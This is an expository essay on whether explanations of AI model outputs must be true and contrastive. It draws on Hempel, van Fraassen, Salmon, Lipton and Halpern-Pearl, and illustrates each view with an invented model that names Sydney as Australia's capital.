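# Must an explanation of an AI model's output be true? Factive and contrastive standards of explanation

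## What it means for an explanation of an output to be true, and what it means for it to be contrastive

An explanation of an AI model's output answers the question of why the model gave that output for a particular input. A developer may want one to repair a fault, and a loan applicant may want one to contest a bank's rejection. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over what an answer to a why-question needs to count as an explanation, and machine learning researchers have borrowed some of their terms, including "factive" and "contrastive". A factive standard requires an explanation to be true, and a contrastive standard requires it to explain why one thing happened rather than another. An explanation can meet both standards, either one, or neither.

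### From prompt to output

Take an invented case. A language model receives the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and answers "Sydney". The capital is in fact Canberra.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic then transforms these lists, using the weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted. The last layer yields one raw score, the logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula named softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

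Pr(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose "Sydney" has a logit of 24, "Canberra" 23 and "Melbourne" 21, while every other token has a logit close to 0. Softmax then gives "Sydney" a probability of about 70.5%, "Canberra" 26% and "Melbourne" 3.5%, and the other tokens almost none. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so logits of 4, 3 and 1 would give the same ratios among the three cities. The gap of 1 between "Sydney" and "Canberra" makes "Sydney" e (about 2.7) times as probable.

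In the last step, the software either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same model would answer "Canberra" to the same prompt about one time in four.

### What has to be true

Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum, and the statements offered to explain it the explanans. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, adopted these terms and illustrated them with a thermometer whose mercury first drops and then rises when it is plunged into hot water. The explanans consists of particular conditions (a glass tube, mercury inside it, hot water around it) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand. The glass warms first and makes more room, so the column falls. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did, so the column rises. In their account, the explanandum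 follows logically from the explanans.

In the Australian case, the explanandum is that the model answered "Sydney" to this prompt, which is true even though the answer was wrong. The two are easy to confuse because "Why Sydney?" can be read in two ways. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel distinguished why-questions that seek an explanation from those that seek reasons for believing something. There are no good reasons to believe that Sydney is the capital, but someone seeking an explanation takes for granted that the model answered "Sydney" and is looking for a cause, or something like one.

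A factive standard may require truth of the explanandum (what is explained), of the explanans (what explains it), or of the claim that one explains the other. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defines factivity as requiring the first two to be true. The requirement on the explanandum is hardly controversial, since nobody can explain why the model answered "Melbourne" if it actually answered "Sydney". Lange (2008), replying to a reader's question on a philosophy website, made the parallel point about causes that Jones's smoking cannot have caused his lung cancer if he never smoked or never had lung cancer.

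True statements on both sides are not enough for an explanation. The prompt about Australia has five words and the model answered "Sydney", but the number of words may have had nothing to do with the answer. Hempel and Oppenheim found that even a valid deduction from true premises can fail to explain its conclusion. One such deduction starts from the true law that all metals conduct heat well and adds the premise "If it is the case that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal, then Everest is snowcapped." This premise is true simply because Everest is snowcapped, and together with the law it entails that Everest is snowcapped. But the heat conduction of metals explains nothing about snow. The problem is that, given the law, nobody could verify the added premise without first verifying that Everest is snowcapped. Hempel and Oppenheim added a condition to exclude such cases.

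Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that the sentences in the explanans be true is the one that matters most for AI models. They rejected a milder rule, under which strong support from the available evidence would be enough, for a reason that also applies to these models. Suppose researchers have good evidence in March for one account of why the model answered "Sydney", and better evidence in June overturns it. Under the milder rule, the account was the correct explanation in March and stopped being so in June. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that in ordinary usage we would say such an account had looked probable but had never been the explanation. This seems right, because the model's computation was the same in both months.

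### Comparing explanations before anyone knows which is true

The truth requirement makes it hard to compare rival explanations. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. One hypothesis is that it treats the largest city of any country as the capital, and another is that it associates Australia unusually strongly with Sydney. The same model correctly answers "Ottawa" for Canada and "Ankara" for Turkey, neither of which is its country's largest city. A researcher will want to say that the second hypothesis explains the whole pattern better, and to count that in its favour. But on a strictly factive reading, saying that a hypothesis explains anything already implies that it is true.

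In *We Need Non-Factive Metaphysical Explanation*, Bertrand argues that there must be a notion of explanation that does not require truth, because metaphysicians so often defend a theory on the grounds that it explains something better than its rivals do. For example, realists and nominalists disagree about what makes two red things resemble each other. Realists hold that the things share a universal, redness, while nominalists hold that they merely belong to the same class. Realists argue that their theory is preferable because it explains resemblance better. But if only true theories explain, that argument assumes its conclusion, since realism would have to be true to explain resemblance better. Nominalists, in turn, could not concede that realism explains anything without giving up their own view.

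The standard reply is that philosophers have long had such a notion, which they call potential explanation. *Why it doesn’t matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* (2014) defines a potential explanation of a fact as a hypothesis that would explain the fact if it were true. According to Hempel, scientists need the idea when they ask whether an untested law would account for some phenomenon, and historians need it when they credit the discarded phlogiston theory with explaining certain aspects of combustion. Lange similarly paraphrases a comparison of rival theories as "if theory A is true, then it explains this but not that". On this reading, the researcher is comparing potential explanations and does not beg the question.

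Bertrand objects to both definitions of a potential explanation. Defining it as one that could have been a true explanation excludes accounts with impossible contents, and he thinks some of those should count. For example, a contradiction, like any other conjunction, should be explained by its two halves, even though they cannot both be true. The "if it were true" definition has a different problem, in his view. Metaphysical theses are usually necessary if true, so the nominalist thinks realism is impossible, but can still accept that if things did share universals, the sharing would explain their resemblance. If accepting that conditional is enough to offer the explanation, the nominalist can offer it too, and the realist loses the advantage. Bertrand's own solution uses structural equation models, a formal tool from the study of causation.

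These objections are much weaker when applied to a trained network. Both hypotheses about the Sydney answer describe ways the model could have turned out, so "would explain if true" picks out a real possibility. The researcher can treat them as claims about which weights training produced, and training could have produced others. If they were instead claims about what the fixed weights compute from a given prompt, a false one would be necessarily false, much like a false thesis in metaphysics, because that computation is arithmetic. It is also harmless that both camps accept the conditional, since they need to agree on what each hypothesis would explain before they can compare the hypotheses. The credit belongs to the hypothesis in the "if" clause, regardless of who accepts the conditional.

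Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 account also supports the reply. Bertrand complains that those who start from a non-factive notion and then add truth to it leave the starting notion unanalysed. Hempel and Oppenheim started from such a notion and did analyse it. They defined a potential explanans by its logical relations to the explanandum, and then defined an explanans as a potential explanans that is also true. Their purely deductive account has since fallen out of favour, but defining the terms in this order does not depend on it.

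So the argument from comparison shows that people who are still searching need to talk about explanations that may be false, but not that an account known to be false explains why the model answered "Sydney". A stronger case for non-factive explanation would have to come from accounts that people value despite knowing they are false, such as idealizations like the frictionless planes and ideal gases that Lange mentions.

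### Why this rather than that

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, the output that occurred, and Q is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that a good answer must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A factor that favoured P and Q equally therefore doesn't explain why P occurred rather than Q.

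Suppose the following is true of the imagined model. Contributions to a token's score add up. The word "Australia" in the prompt contributes 21 to the scores of "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", and next to nothing to the score of any other token. A learned association between Australia and Sydney contributes another 3 to "Sydney" alone, and the word "capital" contributes 2 to "Canberra" alone. The scores are therefore 24 for "Sydney", 23 for "Canberra" and 21 for "Melbourne". The training text mentioned Canberra often, and the prompt came with no hidden instructions. Given these facts, we can classify four answers to the question about "Sydney" as follows.

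| | Why "Sydney"? | Why "Sydney" rather than "Canberra"? |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanans true** | The word "Australia" raised the scores of Australian cities. | The association with Australia added 3 to "Sydney"; "Canberra" had no such boost, and the word "capital" added only 2 to it. |
| **Explanans false** | A hidden instruction told the model to name an Australian city. | The training text never mentioned Canberra. |

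Only the answers in the top row meet the factive standard, and only those in the right-hand column distinguish the fact from the foil. The word "Australia" and the supposed instruction, in the left-hand column, would have favoured "Canberra" just as much. An answer's truth is therefore independent of whether it is contrastive. The bottom-right answer is false, but it would explain the contrast very well if it were true, which makes it a potential contrastive explanation.

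Changing the foil can change which facts explain an output. The 21 points from the word "Australia" help explain why the model said "Sydney" rather than "Paris", but not why it said "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, traces the emphasis on contrast to Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation and points out that the foil need not be another output. One can also ask why the developers used this model rather than a different one that might have answered otherwise. He thinks contrast is useful for narrowing a request but denies that all explanations are contrastive. A person may want to know in general how a prediction came about, and for a simple enough model, a full description of the function that computes it will answer that. Narrowing a request also leaves out other questions. Someone who asks only which change to a loan application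 would have reversed the decision is not asking whether the bank should have used that model.

Computer scientists often use the word "contrastive" differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the question "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" as an example of a contrastive explanation, and the methods they describe return a changed input that would have led to a different output. For the Sydney case, such a method might return "If the prompt had read 'The Australian parliament sits in', the model would have answered 'Canberra'." Páez objects that this is a counterfactual statement and that philosophers mean something else by a contrastive explanation. He notes that in philosophy an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must be factual, just like an answer to "why P?". A statement about what would have brought about Q is hypothetical, and in his view it is not an explanation. Páez applies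 both the factive and the contrastive standard, as philosophers usually do, which would admit only the top right cell of the table.

Räz is more lenient, and counts a request for nearby inputs that would flip a decision as a request for explanatory information, even though it is not a why-question. Either way, the counterfactual about parliament is evidence that the wording made a difference, but it can be true and still leave open what inside the model favoured "Sydney" in the original prompt. A contrastive explanation in the philosophers' sense requires finding out what the difference was.

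### Faithfulness, plausibility and mechanism

People who assess explanations of AI models call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. "The model took the largest city for the capital, as many people do" is highly plausible but unfaithful in the imagined model, since the sizes of cities play no part in the computation. Páez criticizes systems that produce explanations in ordinary language because their output, though closer to everyday causal explanations than that of any other method, is not factive, however plausible it looks. Some designers openly accept this and aim for rationalizations, arguing that people also make up reasons for their own behaviour after the fact and that others still learn something from those reasons.

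Faithfulness is close to truth but not identical to it. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so a simplified account can be quite faithful and still be strictly false. An explanation can also be true without describing the computation. "The training text mentioned Sydney with Australia far more often than Canberra" may be a true account of where the association came from, but it leaves out what happened between prompt and output. A printout of every multiplication would be completely faithful but useless. Räz holds that an account too large to grasp is no explanation, and that the need for an explanation to be graspable is in tension with the need for it to be true.

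A mechanistic explanation cites the model's internal parts, what they do and how they are causally organized. The term is also used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four meanings. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms between input and output, a broader one covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two mainly indicate which research community the work belongs to. The definition used here matches the strictest, so it excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and findings that some internal activity merely correlates with a behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and continues with "B". Components called induction heads find an earlier "A" and attend to the letter after it, which lets the model predict "B" again.

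For the Sydney answer, a mechanistic explanation would identify the part of the network that carries the association with Australia and show what it adds to the scores. Researchers could then switch that part off. If the score of "Sydney" fell from 24 to 21 while "Canberra" stayed at 23, "Canberra" would become the most probable answer. This would be good evidence for the contrastive causal claim that this part of the network made the model answer "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". Mechanistic researchers often look for circuits, which are small sub-networks that carry out one behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe use "faithful" in a narrower and more measurable sense, to describe a circuit that closely replicates the full model's performance on a task. A high score on such a test is evidence that the explanation is true, but not proof, because a sub-network could in principle reach the right answers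 by a different route from the full model.

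## Van Fraassen's three tests for an answer to a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that judging the answer requires knowing exactly what the question was. In chapter 5 of *The Scientific Image* (1980), he includes both truth and contrast in this account and offers three tests for telling a good answer from a poor one.

### What a why-question contains

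Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want any of several explanations. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose it over the other fruit in the garden. Van Fraassen therefore identifies a why-question by three things. The topic, P, is the statement that the event happened. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes P. The relevance relation, R, determines what kind of reason the questioner wants.

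Suppose an engineer and the colleague who assembled the training text both ask why the model said "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The engineer wants to know what happened between the prompt and the output, while her colleague wants to know what in the training text was responsible. For van Fraassen, these are two different questions, even though they have the same topic and contrast class.

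A question arises only if the background knowledge K implies that P is true and the other members of the contrast class X are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. If the model said "Melbourne", the right response to "Why 'Sydney'?" is to correct the questioner. A question can arise and still have no good answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only a small share of them. Untreated syphilis explains why a man has paresis and his brothers, who never had syphilis, do not. But if every member of his country club had untreated syphilis, it does not explain why he fell ill rather than one of the others, and no better answer is known.

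An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true only if P and A are true and every other member of X is false. It also counts as an answer only if A stands in the relation R to P and X, which means that A is the kind of reason the questioner asked for. Van Fraassen thinks the word "because" means only that A stands in this relation.

So A has to be true, and a false claim about the training text fails however well it would separate "Sydney" from "Canberra".

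### True answers and false theories

Van Fraassen also claims that a theory can explain something without being true, which seems to contradict this. We say both that Newton's theory explained the tides and that it is incorrect. Darwin argued that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts as well as natural selection does, which makes sense only if a false theory could in principle explain something. According to van Fraassen, "Newton's theory explains the tides" means that there are facts that explain the tides relative to that theory. "We have an explanation" adds that the theory is acceptable. As a constructive empiricist, he holds that an acceptable theory need only fit everything observable.

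The two claims are compatible because A, the statement given in answer, has to be true, but the theory that connects A to P does not. If someone explains a high tide by saying that the moon was overhead, that statement can be true even though the Newtonian theory linking it to the tide is false.

The requirement that a direct answer be true is harder to reconcile with explanation relative to a theory when A itself comes from the theory. In one of van Fraassen's examples, the moon's gravitational pull explains the tides in Newton's theory. General relativity has no such force, so "because the moon pulled on the sea" looks strictly false as a direct answer. The most natural reading is that explanation relative to a theory is close to potential explanation, which does not require truth, while a direct answer must be true.

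### The tests, with invented numbers

Van Fraassen says he has "rather less confidence" in his account of what makes an answer good than in his account of what a why-question is. The three tests concern how probable A is given K, how far A favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and how A compares with other possible answers.

For example, a researcher who cannot yet look inside the model might use the three tests to compare two answers to "Why 'Sydney' rather than 'Canberra' or 'Melbourne'?"

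- The association answer: the model has a learned association between Australia and Sydney that raises the score of "Sydney".
- The training-text answer: the training text mentioned Sydney together with Australia far more often than it mentioned Canberra with Australia.

All the numbers here are invented. Before seeing the output, the researcher gives the training-text answer a 90% chance of being true. She thinks the association has a 65% chance of existing if the training-text answer is true and 15% if it is not, which makes 60% overall. With the association, the chances of "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" are 70%, 26% and 4%. Without it they are 10%, 80% and 10%. (These are roughly the figures that softmax gives for the imagined model with and without the association's 3 points.)

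The test of probability uses everything in K, including the fact that the model said "Sydney". By Bayes' rule, that fact raises the probability of the association answer from 60% to 91% and that of the training-text answer from 90% to 96%, so the training-text answer is slightly more probable.

The test of favouring must exclude the output from K, because otherwise "Sydney" would start with a probability of 1 and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen writes K(Q) for the part of K that remains.

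| K(Q) together with | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "Melbourne" | Odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 46% | 48% | 6% | 0.97 |
| the training-text answer | 49% | 45% | 6% | 1.09 |
| the association answer | 70% | 26% | 4% | 2.69 |
| both answers | 70% | 26% | 4% | 2.69 |

An answer would score highest if, together with K(Q), it implied "Sydney" and ruled out the other cities. Neither answer does, so van Fraassen would look mainly at how much each improves the odds of the topic, "Sydney", against its closest competitor, "Canberra". The association answer improves those odds far more.

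We compare the answers on the same two points, on which they have now split, and also on whether one answer makes the other irrelevant. Van Fraassen illustrates this last point with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, learning that she is a woman doesn't change the probability that she was rejected. Her choice of department "screens off" her sex from the rejection.

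In the same way, the association screens off the training text. The last two rows of the table are identical because, in this example, the text affects the choice of city only through the association. The text does not screen off the association, since adding the association to the training-text answer raises "Sydney" from 49% to 70%.

Van Fraassen restricts this test in two ways that matter for neural networks. First, screening off counts against an answer only if the statement that does the screening is itself an answer to the question asked. The association does not answer the colleague's question about what in the text was responsible, so it does not count against her training-text answer. Second, each stage in a deterministic process is screened off by some other stage that would make an equally good answer. A network computes its scores deterministically. The final scores of 24, 23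 and 21 screen off the association just as the association screens off the text, yet "because 'Sydney' had the highest score" gives the engineer almost no information. Van Fraassen concludes only that an answer is better in some respect than another if it screens off the other and is not screened off by it.

Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining the tests and doubts that a single score would be worth having. For the engineer's purposes, the association answer is clearly better, since it is only slightly less probable (91% against 96%) and does much better on favouring. If she had found the association only 5% likely even after seeing the output, it would be hard to say which answer she should prefer, and he does not try to settle such cases.

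### How probable does the explanation have to make the output?

Carl Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanans to be true. Hempel also required it to give good grounds for believing that the explanandum occurred, which for statistical explanations meant a high probability. Van Fraassen takes "high" to mean above one half, while Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, put it close to 1. The association answer, at 70%, would pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

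Untreated syphilis explains paresis without making it probable, so Hempel's requirement of high probability seems too strong. It is also too weak, because a fact can meet it without explaining anything. If almost all colds clear up within a week with or without vitamin C, the fact that John took vitamin C gives excellent grounds for believing that his cold cleared up, but it doesn't explain why it did. Wesley Salmon, who gave this example, replaced high probability with statistical relevance, where A is relevant to E if Pr(E|A) differs from Pr(E). As Salmon (1989) explains in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument. Salmon's earlier theory treated it as a collection of relevant factors, which need not make the outcome likely.

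Valentino and Freitas describe Salmon as requiring an explanation to raise the probability of what it explains, but by van Fraassen's account he required only that it raise or lower that probability. Salmon imagined an equal mixture of uranium-238 and polonium-214 atoms in which one atom decays and makes a Geiger counter click. If it was a uranium atom, that is the correct explanation, even though uranium decays far less readily than polonium, so this information makes the click less probable.

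Requiring an increase, Pr(E|A,K) > Pr(E|K), is a natural compromise. It excludes the vitamin C explanation and allows the syphilis one. It also excludes a case that Nancy Cartwright used against Salmon, in which someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90% of plants, and one plant survives. The spraying changed that plant's chance of survival, but nobody would say the plant is alive because of the spraying.

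### Taking the output out of what is known

The compromise needs a way to set aside the known output, and van Fraassen admits he cannot say much about how to select K(Q). In the 1980s, Peter Gärdenfors proposed the more definite procedure of removing the explanandum E from K while giving up as little else as possible, which leaves K⁻. A then explains E for this questioner if K did not already contain A and Pr(E|A,K⁻) > Pr(E|K⁻). In the example, the association raises the probability of "Sydney" from 46% to 70%, so it qualifies.

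To remove the output from K, we have to delete "The model said 'Sydney'" and enough other sentences that it no longer follows from the rest. If K contains "The log shows 'Sydney'" and "The log is accurate", for example, at least one of those has to go too. A further difficulty arises with a network if K⁻ includes the prompt and all the weights. The probability of "Sydney" can then be calculated as 70.5%, and the claim about the association cannot raise it, because that claim also follows from the weights. For a reasoner who knew the weights and could do all the calculations, no true statement about the inside of the model would count as explanatory on this criterion. How much an answer raises the probability therefore depends partly on what the questioner has not yet worked out.

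Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger, in *The Logic of Explanatory Power* (2011), turn the idea into a measure of how much less surprising a hypothesis A makes the explanandum E:

Power = [Pr(A|E) − Pr(A|not-E)] / [Pr(A|E) + Pr(A|not-E)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if A guarantees E, 0 if A makes no difference, and −1 if A rules E out. The probability of the association is about 0.913 if the model says "Sydney" and 0.333 if it does not, so

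Power = (0.913 − 0.333) / (0.913 + 0.333) ≈ 0.47

The training-text answer scores only 0.06. The ranking agrees with van Fraassen's test of favouring, but the measure does not use a contrast class. It groups all other outputs as "not-E", so a factor that raised the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" equally while lowering that of "Paris" could score well without favouring "Sydney" over "Canberra".

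The score also does not depend on how likely A is to be true. A secret instruction that forced the model to say "Sydney" would get a perfect 1 even if the researcher were sure that no such instruction existed. This is acceptable in a measure of how well a hypothesis would explain the output if it were true, but it means that a high score cannot replace the test of probability, let alone the requirement that A be true.

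### Where probability misleads

Some facts raise the probability of an event without explaining it. Suppose a barometer falls exactly when a storm is coming. The falling barometer makes the storm certain, so it gets Schupbach and Sprenger's maximum score of 1, but it doesn't explain the storm. Their measure presupposes that someone has already judged the fact to be explanatory, so they need not count this as a mistake. But anyone who used probability-raising to decide what is explanatory would wrongly count the barometer as an explanation. Similarly, a signal inside a network that appears whenever the model is about to say "Sydney", but has no effect on what it says, would predict that output without explaining it.

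The flagpole example shows the same problem with deduction. From the height of a 100-foot pole and the angle of the sun, we can calculate that its shadow is 75 feet long. We can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 100 feet high.

Van Fraassen replies that the asymmetry comes from the relevance relation and that a change of context can reverse it. He tells a story about a tower whose owner had killed the maid he loved. According to a servant, the owner built it high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love. Van Fraassen suggests that in this context the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. The story does not quite show this, because the owner's earlier wish for a shadow of that length explains the height. Van Fraassen himself says that the relevant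 cause in the story is a person's desires. So the direction from cause to effect stays the same, and the story supports the view that relevance has to be causal.

Other facts explain an event without raising its probability. In Germund Hesslow's 1976 example, a contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. Suppose, with invented figures, that thrombosis strikes 10 in 10,000 pregnant women, 3 in 10,000 women on the pill, and 1 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill. If half the women who do not take the pill become pregnant, the rate among women not on the pill is 5.5 in 10,000. Taking the pill then lowers the probability of thrombosis from 5.5 to 3 in 10,000, even though it may have caused a particular woman's thrombosis.

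Van Fraassen discusses a similar case from Cartwright, in which smoking makes no overall difference to heart disease but raises the risk both among people who exercise and among people who don't. He counts an answer as favouring the topic if it does so within each relevant group. This helps with the pill, which triples the risk for women who are not pregnant. But to pick the right groups, one must already know that pregnancy matters and how the pill affects it, and the overall probabilities do not supply this causal knowledge. The same pattern could occur in a network. One part might add 1 to the score of "Sydney" while switching off another part that would have added 4. Its overall effect is to make "Sydney" less probable, although its direct contribution raises the score.

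Van Fraassen's test of favouring is more lenient than probability-raising in one respect, because an answer can pass it while slightly lowering the probability of the outcome it explains. He imagines 1,000 possible outcomes, ten of which have a probability of 0.099 each and the rest almost none. Once we learn A, the outcome that occurred, which was one of the ten, has a probability of 0.090, and every other outcome has about 0.001. It was tied with nine others and is now about a hundred times as probable as any of them. He thinks A can be a good answer to why this outcome occurred rather than the others, and a theory based only on the probability of the explanandum would not capture this.

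### Does the contrast add anything?

Peter Lipton's Difference Condition replaces probabilities with causes. An explanation must cite a cause that favoured P when no corresponding event favoured Q. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, compares this with a slightly earlier proposal by David Lewis, who required an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably not have been in the history of a visit to Oxford. Lewis's proposal therefore requires a judgement about a visit that never took place, while Lipton's requires only the facts that Monash invited him and Oxford did not.

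Lipton's version is easier to check for a network, since researchers can inspect the computation that took place. But it is designed for events that either happen or don't, whereas influences on a score vary in size. In the imagined model, the association added 3 to "Sydney", and the word "capital" added 2 to "Canberra". If any boost to "Canberra" counts as a corresponding event, the condition fails, even though "Sydney" came out ahead because its boost was larger. The condition works only if "corresponding" means something like "at least as large", and then the explanation has to include the sizes of the influences.

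Some philosophers doubt that contrast adds anything. Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" simply means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about a conjunction, and David-Hillel Ruben had similar doubts. According to Miller, Lipton replied that explaining the conjunction requires a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Someone who asks why a model classified a picture as a crow rather than a magpie already knows that the picture shows a bird and doesn't need an account of the beak and feathers.

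The Sydney case gives a further reason to resist Temple's translation. The model gives only one answer, so "it said 'Sydney' and not 'Canberra'" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "it said 'Sydney' and not 'Paris'". Yet the two questions need different answers, since the word "Australia" helps to answer only the one about "Paris". It is hard to see why they would if each question were only about the conjunction. Ruben could reasonably respond that there is one full explanation of the output and that the foil only determines which part of it to mention. But he would then have to concede that nobody can tell whether a partial explanation is good without knowing the foil, and every explanation of a large network that a person can read is partial.

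A useful contrast can also be between outputs for different prompts. Miller, who extends Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of explanation to contrasts, distinguishes questions about an alternative that never happened from questions about two things that both happened. "Why did the model get Australia wrong but Canada right?" is about two actual outputs, so answering it means comparing the two computations that produced them.

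### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987) objected that van Fraassen's formal definition places no restriction on the relevance relation, R. If R can be any relation, they argued, then for any two true statements there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, retell their main example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A correct description of the positions of the stars and planets, from which astrological theory lets one derive the date, would then be an answer. It could be entirely true and favour the topic as strongly as any answer can.

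Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads van Fraassen. He says in the same chapter that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context selects only from the factors that accepted science allows. Astrology is not accepted science, so he would reject the question. This answers the charge that anything can count as an explanation, but the restriction appears in his discussion of causation, not in the definition.

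Kitcher and Salmon had anticipated some restriction and thought it would force van Fraassen to give up his empiricism, because he would have to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe. Lloyd and Anderson deny that he would have to give it up. They argue that we can decide which relations are objective only by using our accepted theories, so a realist and an empiricist will accept and reject the same explanations in practice.

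For a trained network, the obvious restriction is to require that an answer be causally relevant. Van Fraassen would not want this restriction for science as a whole, because he thinks some good explanations, such as those that use Pauli's exclusion principle in physics, are not causal. But little is lost by adopting it for questions about how a prompt led to an output. It rules out explanations that cite the barometer or the flagpole's shadow. It also rules out "because the prompt has five words", which is true of the Australian prompt and would be allowed as an answer if the relevance relation were unrestricted. Researchers can test whether the word count is causally relevant by rewording the prompt at different lengths and seeing whether the output changes.

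The restriction also makes the factive standard more demanding. On van Fraassen's definition, "because" asserts no causal connection, so an answer can be true when A and P are both true and A is the right kind of fact. Suppose researchers wrongly believe that a certain part of the network causes the Sydney answer. "Because that part was active" cites a true fact that is relevant according to their accepted theory, so it is a good answer by van Fraassen's standards. If relevance has to be causal in fact, it is not an explanation, and the researchers would find this out by switching the part off.

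## Definitions that depend on what the listener already believes

A fact can be true, causal and well matched to the foil and still explain nothing to someone who already knew it. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have made the output different. They argue that a definition must also take into account what the listener already believes about each fact an explainer could offer.

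A listener who is already sure of a fact learns nothing new from hearing it, but one who thinks it very unlikely may not accept it. A definition of explanation therefore has to settle when belief in a fact counts for offering it and when it counts against. An older formal definition, proposed in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005), excludes facts that the listener is certain of and rates the rest partly by how probable the listener finds them.

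Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from Gärdenfors. Mr Johansson has lung cancer and worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where Johansson worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about the job needs to hear how asbestos fibres are connected with cancer.

### Four conditions

Halpern and Pearl start with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Factors outside the model set the starting values, and a context is one complete setting of those factors. The listener's background knowledge K is the set of contexts she considers possible.

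For example, suppose the imagined model that answered "Sydney" runs in an app with a web search, and that the software always picks the token with the highest score. Three things affect the answer:

- A is 1 if the model has the learned association between Australia and Sydney, and 0 if not.
- S is 1 if the web search is on, and 0 if it is off.
- H is 1 if a hidden instruction tells the model to say "Sydney", and 0 if not.

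When the search is on, the model normally copies "Canberra" from a web page. The hidden instruction, if there is one, overrides everything else. The answer is therefore "Sydney" if there is a hidden instruction (H = 1), or if the association exists (A = 1) and the search is off (S = 0). Otherwise it is "Canberra". In fact the association exists, the search was off, and there was no hidden instruction.

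A fact X explains an output E relative to K if it meets four conditions:

1. E is true in every context in K, so the listener takes it for granted that the model said "Sydney".
2. In every context in K where X is true, X is a sufficient cause of E.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, which means that no part of X would meet the second condition by itself.
4. X is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the listener does not know X but has not ruled it out either.

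"Sufficient cause" has a technical meaning here. The simplest test of whether X caused E is to ask whether E would have happened without X, but this test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. The forest would have burned even without the first match. So they allow us to suppose that the second match was never lit, and then ask whether the first one makes a difference. It does, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

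The second condition is about causes. It therefore rules out explaining the flagpole's height by its shadow, since changing the shadow would not change the height.

### One output and two listeners

Two people ask why the app said "Sydney". The developer turned the search off, but she doesn't know whether the model strongly links Australia with Sydney. A customer has read that it does, but he doesn't know whether the search was on. Both understand how the app works, and neither can rule out a hidden instruction.

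| Statement | For the developer | For the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the association (true) | Explains the answer | He knew it already |
| The search was off (true) | She knew it already | Explains the answer |
| There was a hidden instruction (false) | Explains the answer | Explains the answer |

In the first two rows, as in the Johansson case, each true statement explains the output to one person and is useless to the other.

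The third row shows that the definition does not require truth. No hidden instruction existed, but both listeners consider one possible, and it would have caused the answer if it had existed. That is enough to meet all four conditions. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that their definition "makes no reference to the 'actual world'", only to what the listener believes. They therefore define a potential explanation relative to a listener. Even the explanandum has to be true only in the contexts the listener considers possible, although they mention that one may want to require more.

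For listeners who don't know how the app works, Halpern and Pearl have a more general definition, in which an explanation combines a fact with a statement about causal relationships. Read literally, this version still requires the fact to be new. That would exclude someone who knows about Johansson's job but not its link to cancer, even though their introduction treats that person as having something to learn. A better definition would require only that the listener not already know both parts.

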